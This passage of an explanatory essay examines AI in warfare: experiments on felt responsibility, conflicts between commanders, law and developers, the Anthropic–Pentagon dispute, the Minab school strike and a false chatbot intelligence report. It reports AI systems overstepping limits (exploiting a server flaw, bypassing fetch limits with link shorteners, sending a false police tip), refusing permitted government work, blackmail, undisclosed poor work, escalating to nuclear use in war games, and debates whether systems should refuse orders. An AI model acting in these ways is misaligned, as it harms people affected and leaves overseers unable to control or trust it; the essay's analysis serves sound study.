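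A later brain-imaging study found weaker signs of agency when people followed orders, but no significant difference between civilians and officer cadets, according to Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain*. It is therefore unclear how much military life changes the sense of agency.

Two experiments at Belgium's Royal Military Academy more closely resemble targeting decisions. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) had 31 cadets play drone operators deciding whether to attack an enemy. In the hard cases, an attack might kill up to 30 allied soldiers, while holding back would lead to the deaths of five. The cadets worked with basic visual help, with an added risk display, or with a system that recommended whether to attack.

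The cadets rated their responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was 84 with basic help, 72 with the risk display and 59 with recommendations. But the type of support did not significantly affect how often they attacked or their sense of agency, as measured by intentional binding. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on attacks.

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, ran a similar task with 36 cadets and officers and added risks to civilians and infrastructure. Felt responsibility fell from 75 without AI advice to 69 with it, and from 73 to 71 when participants had 4 seconds to decide instead of 15. The researchers reported a difference in attack rates only between types of scenario, with participants attacking in 60% of the morally difficult cases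 and 96% of those where an attack was clearly justified.

AI support made these cadets and officers say they felt less responsible, but there is no good evidence that it made them more willing to attack. In the 2022 shock experiment, participants who felt more responsible ordered fewer shocks. But this is a correlation, and people who had ordered few shocks may have found it easier to accept responsibility for them.

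### From a die roll to a strike order

Rahwan told Scientific American that "the degree of cheating can be enormous". That is true of the share of people who cheated, but no one in the first study could gain more than 25 cents by lying, and the lies cost only the research budget. Most people are far more reluctant to kill than to misreport a die roll. A commander also has to worry about courts and superiors, and has lawyers and staff who can ask what an order means. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, which could deter some bad orders.

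Higher stakes could also make vagueness more attractive. An officer who could go to prison for an explicit order has a strong reason to avoid giving one, while someone who can comfortably admit to a 25-cent lie has little reason to be vague. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is stronger. The die-roll results are good evidence that the way people give instructions can change what they ask for, but weak evidence about how often this would happen with lethal orders.

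### What did the commander want?

To identify misuse, investigators need to know what the person wanted. Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned people to different reporting methods, so each group should have had a similar share of people inclined to cheat. Only 5% cheated when they reported die rolls themselves, while about half did when they could choose example data for a machine. For many of these people, whether they would cheat depends on the method available to them.

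A commander might ask a targeting system to list whatever targets would most weaken a town. He may have wanted to destroy its food all along, which would make this misuse, even though the order looks innocent. He may never have planned to attack food but be content when the system lists the grain stores. Or he may have wanted only a long list and deliberately avoided thinking about what would be on it.

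An intention can be clear even if an opportunity created it. Someone who steals because a shop left its till open still means to steal. If the commander sees the grain stores, understands what they are and approves them as targets in order to starve the town, this is misuse, whatever gave him the idea. A commander who never looks is a harder case, because his wish may not be definite enough to count as either wanting this harm or not wanting it.

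The counterfactual test does not settle that case either. Under the test, the commander is at fault, because a careful commander would have given a narrower order and the system did what its developers intended. But the same commander might have done no harm with a system that required him to name each type of building he wanted to hit. Investigators would need to test different ways of giving the instructions, as well as replacing the commander or the system.

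They could also ask whether he would have signed an explicit order to destroy the town's grain stores. If so, he was probably willing to starve the town. A refusal could mean that he didn't want the food destroyed, or that he wanted it destroyed without having to say so, and he may not know which himself.

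## When an AI departs from an order, whose intentions count?

A commander asks a targeting system for the targets that would most weaken a town, and the system leaves out the grain stores, which he wanted included. But the army's rules forbid attacks that aim to starve civilians, and the company that built the system trained it to follow such rules. Whether the system is misaligned depends on whether it should serve the commander, the army or the company. It is aligned if alignment means doing what the company intended, but the commander could object that he doesn't answer to the company.

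### One system, several principals

The principals of a military system, the people and bodies it acts for, influence it at different stages. The developer shapes its behaviour before the military uses it. The state makes the laws and the rules of engagement, a commander sets the aim, and an operator types the instruction. These principals usually agree, since none of them wants to strike the wrong target, for example. When they disagree, the system can do what one of them wants while defying another.

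| What the system does | Commander's order | State's law | Developer's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists grain stores to help starve a town | Follows | Breaks | Breaks |
| Leaves the grain stores out | Breaks | Follows | Follows |
| Lawfully attacks a tank column by itself, though the developer's contract rules out autonomous attacks | Follows | Follows | Breaks |
| Declines to explain how a captured bomb works, because the developer trained it for the general public | Breaks | Permits either | Follows |

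Something like the last case happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency. The agency was using the commercial version of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and the model refused some of its prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic then worked with the government to fix this. The refusals followed from choices Anthropic had made for ordinary customers, but the company did not want to obstruct disease control. So even a single principal's intentions can conflict, because the rules a developer trains into a system may not produce what the developer wants in a particular case.

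LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, borrows a framework from economics, where a principal hands a task to an agent who may not do what the principal wants. LaCroix locates misalignment along three axes:

- **Objectives.** The goal that engineers write into a system is only a stand-in for what people want. Software that predicts crime, for example, learns from arrest records, which measure where police have been active better than they measure crime.
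- **Information.** People cannot fully observe or verify what the system is doing. This can lead to harm even when the objective is right.
- **Principals.** The people concerned want different things, so serving some of them means failing others.

The seed warehouse case involved a problem of objectives, because night-time lorries were a poor indicator of ammunition, and a problem of information, because the officer could not see why the software had applied its label. Better data and tools could help with both. The grain stores case is a problem of principals, and more accurate software would not settle whether to obey the commander or the law.

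LaCroix concludes that a system can be well aligned with one principal and misaligned with another at the same time, so calling a complex system "aligned" means little without saying with whom. This seems right, but it doesn't settle which principal should prevail. LaCroix also counts the people a system affects as possible principals, which is awkward in war. A missile affects the crew of an enemy tank, but no army wants a missile that serves their interests. Civilians have a much better claim to protection, and the laws of war protect them even if they never instruct the system.

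Armies already rank their principals through a chain of command that operates under the law. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, build this into a proposed test for US military AI. They define alignment as consistency with the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that human commanders set, and add that a system must stay within lawful orders. For example, a drone circling in search of a target must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires. If the commander's goal is unlawful, the parts of this definition conflict. On the most natural reading, the law takes priority, so the system that left out the grain stores would pass the test.

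### Refusing an unlawful strike

Suppose the commander now explicitly orders the system to destroy the grain stores so that the town will starve. International law forbids starving civilians as a method of warfare, and the system tells him it won't carry out the order. The order is attempted misuse. The refusal is misalignment by the standard of the commander's intentions, but it is what the system should do under the state's law. Both labels can apply to one event because each is judged against different people's intentions.

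One argument for such refusals is that delegation removes people who might have refused. A commander who orders a massacre needs soldiers to carry it out, and some of them may decline or report him. If software does their work and obeys every order, he needs fewer people to cooperate. A refusal also produces evidence, because a commander who has to override a warning that his order is unlawful will find it hard to claim later that he only wanted a long list of targets.

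One argument against letting military systems refuse orders is that a court can't try software, as it could a soldier who wrongly refuses to fire while his unit is under attack. Another is that commanders need to predict what their equipment will do. A system can also misjudge the law or the facts. A faulty label like the one that got a seed merchant's warehouse bombed could just as easily lead a system to protect an arms depot. An enemy who learned what triggers refusals could try to protect its shells by storing them behind sacks of grain.

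Even a very accurate system could be wrong most of the times it refuses an order, because unlawful orders should be rare. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 100,000 orders are unlawful, and the system refuses 95% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones. It would stop 95 unlawful orders and 999 lawful ones, so about 91% of its refusals would be mistakes. Commanders would soon learn to override refusals without reading the explanation, much as officers stop checking labels that are nearly always right.

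The remaining objection is about who writes the rules for refusing orders. A state that trains a system to refuse orders that its own law forbids is enforcing that law on its officers. But if a private company trains a system to refuse lawful orders, it gains some control over a government's armed forces, even though voters can't remove its executives.

These objections are strongest against a refusal that nobody can override. A system could instead hold the order and send it to a second officer or a military lawyer. That would delay the final decision but keep it within the state. There is usually ample time for such a review when the order is part of a plan to starve a town, but a missile defence crew often has too little. A commander can look for another way if the system declines openly, but he will have a false picture of the battle if it pretends to comply.

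### Anthropic and the Department of War

The most prominent dispute over a developer's limits on military use is between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the government's current name for the Department of Defense. It began as a disagreement about a contract, and the disputed limits could not by themselves have made Claude refuse anything.

The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users, since March 2025, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

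On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

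Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a phase-out of up to six months for some, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. The war with Iran began a day later, and Claude's role in the strikes is disputed.

The department mainly argued that authority over how the country fights belongs to elected leaders and the officers they appoint, within limits set by Congress and the courts. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In a memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael added the security argument that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders also said at a meeting in December that the department would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception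 to one of the company's limits. If his account is right, that requirement would have been close to a real veto.

Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit because AI enables kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

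The evidence in the California case undermined the claim that Anthropic could sabotage an operation. The company had no technical means of enforcing the policy. After delivering a model, it could not change it, shut it down or see the department's prompts. Judge Rita Lin noted that the government had moved away from the claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the department to evaluate like hardware (Huamani, *Judge*, 2026). This is a serious problem, but it applies to Anthropic's competitors too.

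On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. She also found that it had violated the procurement law it relied on, which defines a supply chain risk in terms of what an "adversary" might do, such as sabotage. She pointed out that the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a contract, saying "we are very close here", which was hard to reconcile with a belief that the company was hostile.

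The government won the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as accepting that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but holding that the definition of risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On the point about delivered models, the majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is the best version of the security argument, since a company could train its next model to refuse tasks that its last one performed. However, the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it for use.

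Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The disagreement partly resembles the one about refusals. This is because an open limit and hidden sabotage can both deny a commander something he wants, but he can plan around the open limit.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take it. Neither ruling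 forces the department to buy from Anthropic. A government lawyer had said the department intended to finish removing the company's products by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

### How each side could call the other's system misaligned

The department wants a system that will carry out any lawful request. To the department, a model whose maker has ruled out some lawful uses serves the wrong principal. If such a model refused to carry out a lawful autonomous attack during a battle, officers could fairly say that it was pursuing ends its users did not intend.

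Anthropic could call the department's preferred system misaligned for two reasons. First, a model that selects and attacks targets unreliably will kill people the department did not want to kill. That would be a failure for both the commander and the developer, and it falls on LaCroix's axes of objectives and information. Second, a model that monitors Americans on a massive scale might do exactly what officials want. The conflict would then be between those officials and the people being monitored, which falls on the axis of principals.

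Testing could help settle only some of these arguments. It could show whether a model identifies targets accurately enough for autonomous use, if both sides agreed beforehand on an acceptable error rate. Amodei said that Anthropic's position came from its knowledge of how its models fail, and the department could check that. But testing can't determine how much surveillance a democracy should permit, or whether a company may withhold its product until the legislature decides. A company that declines to sell for a particular use has less power than one that can stop an operation under way, but if only a few companies make the best models, their refusals still give them a lot of power.

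### What current models do with a goal

The contract dispute was about what a model should be allowed to do. Recent incidents show how models have acted when their instructions or surroundings obstructed them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
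- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and left the contact fields blank. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported earlier in the year.

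Those earlier incidents happened during exercises in which Claude had instructions to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic called Claude's actions misaligned, but said that it kept trying to solve the exercises, except in some cases where it tried to stop the task. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. These are Anthropic's accounts of its own products, so they may leave out incidents it missed, but the company had little commercial reason to invent the ones it reported.

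Evidence about war comes from simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from total surrender to thermonuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without numbers. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew about the change.

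Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports that at least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games, and that there were three strategic strikes. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes the 95% as the share of games with nuclear threats. Payne's blog summary, quoted in Belshaw's *It's so over*, supports the first description. It says that models deployed battlefield nuclear weapons in almost all games, and that three-quarters of games reached threats of strategic use. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

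Deadlines changed the results. Against the other models, Claude won all its games without a deadline but only 33% of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. Payne describes one model as apparently passive without a deadline but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons to avoid losing when time was running out. An officer who tested such a model only in slow-moving crises would be misled about how it behaves in fast ones.

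Every game in Payne's experiment produced a winner, which may have encouraged the models to treat the crisis as a contest. The models are also now well behind the best available. No people played, so the experiment does not show whether humans would have done better under the same rules. In 2024 Lamparth and colleagues did compare even older models with national security experts, and found the models significantly more aggressive.

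Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but such models already advise human strategists. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise argues that AI mainly affects how people think about escalation, not launch decisions. If a model never recommends backing down, a planner who asks it for the three best options may not notice that withdrawal is missing.

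### Own ends, literal orders and gaps

An AI system can depart from what a commander wanted in at least three ways. Suppose he orders it to stop lorries from reaching the front tonight.

| Kind of departure | What the system does | Would a better order have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| It pursues its own end | Spares a depot because the building houses the computers it runs on | Probably not |
| It follows the order too literally | Includes lorries carrying food to a hospital, because the order said "lorries" | Yes, if someone had thought of the exception |
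| It fills in what the order left open | Recommends destroying the town's only bridge, because the order did not say how to stop the lorries | Yes, though no order can cover everything |

Most of the incidents on real websites look like the third kind. Claude met an obstacle during a task, and its instructions either did not cover what to do next or did not restrain it enough. The false tip is harder to explain, but it is also hard to see what goal of its own a model could have served by sending it. Payne's games fit the third kind too. The models had to choose how to conduct a crisis, and they used the nuclear weapons among their options. The results do not show that any model had nuclear war as a goal in itself.

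The cybersecurity incidents are closer to following an order too literally. The models were told to attack, and kept attacking when they should have questioned whether the targets were part of the exercise. The incidents also resemble the third kind, because an order to attack a practice network leaves open what to do if the network turns out to be real.

There is some evidence of models pursuing their own ends. Anthropic has published case studies in which models acted against a user's instructions in order to protect another model, shape an evaluation or steer a human coworker. Models resorted to blackmail in earlier test scenarios, though Anthropic reports substantial progress on those. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done poor work on some tasks without disclosing it. LaCroix writes that an AI agent has no inherent values, only what people program into it.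 Even if its aims do come from people, a commander whose system works against his instructions has much the same problem.

The evidence shows all three kinds, but in most of the real-world cases the system kept working on the task and chose means that nobody had approved. When a system refuses, the commander at least knows that it has departed from his order. When it fills a gap in the order, he may see only that the lorries have stopped, and may not learn that the system chose how to stop them until the town needs its bridge. That choice will have come largely from the developer's training, even if the developer never considered bridges.

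## Were the failures of the 2026 Iran war human or machine failures?

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. According to Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, the US military used AI more than in any earlier conflict. Two failures have become public in some detail. On the first day, a US strike hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than a hundred children. That spring, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst had passed on a chatbot's false claim about its cargo. There is no public evidence that anyone wanted either result, or that a system was pursuing its own goals. People and software both seem to have contributed to each failure, but most of the details come from anonymous officials.

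### How a school stayed on a target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school shares a block with buildings used by the naval arm of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Those buildings are a lawful target, as Just Security notes. The school's land was once part of the military compound, but the building had been a school since at least 2016, according to CNN reporting cited by Particle News. Walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a playground and sports markings appeared there years before the attack, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026).

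At least one intelligence analyst noticed the changes and wrote a note about them. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says investigators found two central failures: others missed the note, and the military's systems did not exchange data. The note never reached the main targeting database, which still listed the site as an IRGC facility. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, took its coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data.

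The compound had probably been on CENTCOM's target list for a long time. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a list that the United States has compiled over decades and military lawyers scrutinise. Military experts said staff would have removed the site if they had identified it as a school. Reviewers normally look at each target again in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images in fine detail. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab.

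The databases also contained warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

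The strike came on the morning of 28 February. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* mentions one Tomahawk cruise missile. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter that draws on Bloomberg's investigation, describes two, which hit the school and its grounds. President Trump first blamed Iran and later said he wasn't certain who was responsible. Within a week, the military's own first assessments indicated that the United States was responsible.

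Published death tolls differ, and some count only children:

- Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people in all, according to Cohen.
- Gizmodo gave a total of at least 175.
- Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gave over 170, mostly students.
- WRTV gave 165.
- A United Nations mission reported 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
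- Albergotti gave more than 150.
- Bloomberg counted at least 123 children, according to Erfan.
- The Decoder gave an estimate of 120 children.

### What Maven and Claude did

Palantir, a US data-analysis company, makes the Maven Smart System, which brings intelligence from many sources into one program. Staff can plan a strike in minutes by clicking, dragging and dropping, instead of spending hours or days on it. Maven can also suggest targets and help staff rank them and plan details such as fuel and munitions. Klare reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

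*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's rate works out to about one target every 86 seconds, which suggests that people had little time to reconsider targets once the strikes began. Reviewing each target could still have taken longer than 86 seconds, because many people worked in parallel and had chosen some of the targets long before.

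Sources conflict on whether Maven proposed the school. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site. Albergotti writes that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site that people had probably put on the target list years earlier.

Both accounts could be right. If Maven ranked sites that were already on the list, it could have recommended the compound without being the first to identify it as a target. People would then be responsible for the false classification, and the software would have made a strike more likely or earlier. Maven's records could probably settle this, if they show when the compound's entry arrived, what rank the software gave it, and whether the officer's screen showed how old the information was.

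Claude's role is even less clear. Two sources confirmed to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* that the military used Claude in the attack, but the Pentagon has not said exactly how. Other accounts vary:

- Albergotti describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents for Maven, and says that language models are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions.
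- Lyngaas cites sources who say that tools like Claude sifted through data to flag potential targets for commanders.
- The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

The figure of 1,000 is close to the number of targets the two countries struck that day, so some reports may have confused targets Claude suggested with targets Maven helped process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). That is plausible, since Anthropic could not see the department's prompts.

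Even a summary can influence a strike. If an officer had asked Claude to summarise a file that called the compound a naval base, an accurate summary would have repeated the error. Claude could not have mentioned the analyst's note without access to the system that held it.

Critics also cite Maven's accuracy. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in bad conditions such as poor weather. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. These figures are old, and they probably have little to do with Minab because they measure how well software recognises what is in an image. The error at Minab seems to have come from a written record that nobody had compared with recent images.

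### Who or what the sources blame

Albergotti published his account less than three weeks after the strike. His sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photos to build target lists. The sources said these people failed to recognise subtle changes in the images, and either missed public information about the school or didn't add it to the database. The changes included a playground and new walls, which seem easy to notice when comparing images from different years.

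Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than human-led systems. According to Reuters, even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. This is a good argument that AI could have prevented the strike if someone had set it to look for schools, but weaker evidence that the AI the military used did no harm. Albergotti's sources were former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign, and some of what they described was usual practice rather than what they knew had happened at Minab.

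A Washington Post report from March, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), similarly pointed to a probable intelligence error on the target list. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

CNN's July account puts more of the blame on senior commanders. An analyst who overlooks a playground doesn't know that anything is wrong, but a commander who bypasses a warning about old data knows that some targets may no longer be what they are listed in the database as, even if he doesn't know which ones. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders' decision is the clearest case of fault in the sequence.

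Bloomberg's September account came from officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. According to Chennamkulath's summary, they described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. In his own summary, Erfan adds staffing cuts and describes the office that works to protect civilians as "gutted". His headline, that the Pentagon blamed AI, is an overstatement, because the officials listed AI as one cause among several and the Pentagon has not published any conclusion.

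"Heavy reliance" could also mean different things. Reviewers might have stopped questioning a site because the software presented it as a valid target, which would be automation bias. Or the software might have produced so many strike plans that even sceptical reviewers had no time to question them. Better training might help with automation bias, but only the people who set the pace of the strikes could give reviewers more time.

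Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This and Bloomberg's account could both be true, because people can rely too heavily on software that works as its makers intended. But Palantir has an interest in being cleared, and the lack of public evidence is weak support for its claim while the inquiry remains secret.

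Former officials who spoke to Newsweek similarly said that AI-supported systems had largely done what they were programmed to do, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, said the military deploys these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. If he is right, the software could have met its goal perfectly on 28 February by producing a long list of targets. Nobody seems to have given equal priority to checking which of those targets had become schools.

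Nearly all these accounts agree that the record was out of date, but they disagree about how much AI added to that error. The anonymous sources may have their own reasons for emphasising one cause. Officers could find it convenient to blame software or the DIA, and intelligence officials to blame commanders.

### An inquiry that nobody outside has read

The military normally assesses important strikes in three stages. The first two, which establish whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target, were complete within a week. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, and called the lack of a full review unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

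A US official gave CNN a different explanation. The Pentagon had opened a separate investigation under a general from outside CENTCOM, and the official said this was meant to replace the third stage. The general submitted findings in April, but according to the official, CENTCOM then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Other sources said the Pentagon was "in damage control" and that CENTCOM had restricted access to the interviews, even though the interviews could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes.

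An Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. On 13 July, lawmakers demanded the findings of the Pentagon's inquiry (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Trump told Fox News that month that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report". The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 23 October, according to EconoTimes, or by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared.

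### Changing one thing at a time

For Minab, the answers to the counterfactual test have to be provisional, because they depend on anonymous accounts of what commanders knew.

More careful commanders using the same databases and software would have taken the warnings seriously and asked someone to compare recent images of the compound with older ones. The comparison would probably have revealed the school, and the strike might then have hit only the naval buildings. But nobody has said publicly how many targets carried such warnings. If most of the first day's targets did, taking every warning seriously would have delayed much of the attack.

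Now suppose the same commanders had used a system that forced a re-check. They had already bypassed the databases' warnings about old intelligence, so another warning would probably have changed little. The system would have had to block a strike until someone outside the commanders' control had confirmed the target. Connecting the analyst's tool to the main database might have worked better still, because the correction could then have reached the target list years before the war, when nobody was in a hurry.

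A slower tempo would have helped less directly. The building had been a school for about ten years and nobody had corrected the main record, so more time would not have helped unless someone had the job of using it. But a slower pace would have weakened the commanders' reason for bypassing the warnings. At half an hour per target, fifty analysts could have re-checked 1,000 targets in one ten-hour day. Some targets could not have waited, because people can move, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was among those killed on the first day. But a fixed target such as a naval compound could have waited for the check.

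Armed forces can make this kind of error without AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA worked out the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency and military databases still showed the embassy at its old address. In Iran, a staff without Maven would have started with the same false record, but they would probably have planned fewer strikes on the first day and might have reached the compound later or looked at it for longer. AI's main contribution may therefore have been speed, though its contribution would be larger if Maven's recommendation put the site in the first day's plan.

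The strike thus seems to have required both a human fault and a system fault, as when the commander no longer opened the second photograph of the seed warehouse. But this depends on what counts as "the system". The system was at fault if it includes all the databases and the missing connections between them. If it means only Maven, the same strike might have happened even with Maven working exactly as designed, and the remaining faults would all belong to people and organisations.

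Different labels fit different parts of the sequence:

| Part of the sequence | What seems to have gone wrong | Label that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| The site's record | The analyst's note did not reach the targeting database | Structural, perhaps with negligence by individuals |
| Maven | It processed or recommended a site using a false classification | Mistake, if it had no access to evidence of a school |
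| The warnings | Commanders approved strikes despite knowing that data was old | Recklessness |
| Tempo and staffing | Leaders wanted targets quickly and had cut staff who protect civilians | Structural |

Misuse is not in the table because the people who approved the strike seem to have thought they were hitting a naval base. Misalignment could be added if the inquiry shows that Maven had recent images and still ranked the site highly, for example because its training had led it to give more weight to old database entries than to new images. The cause would then be inside the model, which would count as misalignment under the broad definition that Shah and colleagues use. From what is public, the simpler explanation is that Maven was working from a bad record.

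Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, said that forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and insisted that humans approved the strike, according to Particle News. The retired general David Petraeus also believes that a human made the final decision. Both are probably right, but every version of events in the sources includes human approval, so it doesn't help determine which version is correct.

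### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, with the war under way, a report reached US commanders that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed for CNN in September that the report was false. They relied on four people familiar with the episode. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, and other summaries of their story give this sequence:

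1. An analyst at a special operations command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the cargo included nuclear weapons components.
3. The analyst did not notice the error, and used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report.
4. The report circulated within the military, and commanders began preparing to intercept the ship.
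5. Armed personnel got ready to board, and military aircraft took off.
6. Shortly before the boarding, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's error and stopped the operation.

The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". A boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious dispute with China, but it is much harder to say whether it would have led to fighting.

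The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says that an analyst discovered the use of AI. But in the passage of CNN's story that Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces, officials looked into the analyst's report. The difference matters because, in CNN's version, the person who introduced the error did not catch it.

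CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that its destination was not specified either. CENTCOM, the Pentagon and the special operations command for the Pacific did not answer requests for comment. The reason officials decided to look again also seems to be unknown. If they did so as part of a routine check, the episode is partly a success for that check, but if they did so because one officer happened to be suspicious, the ship's crew were lucky.

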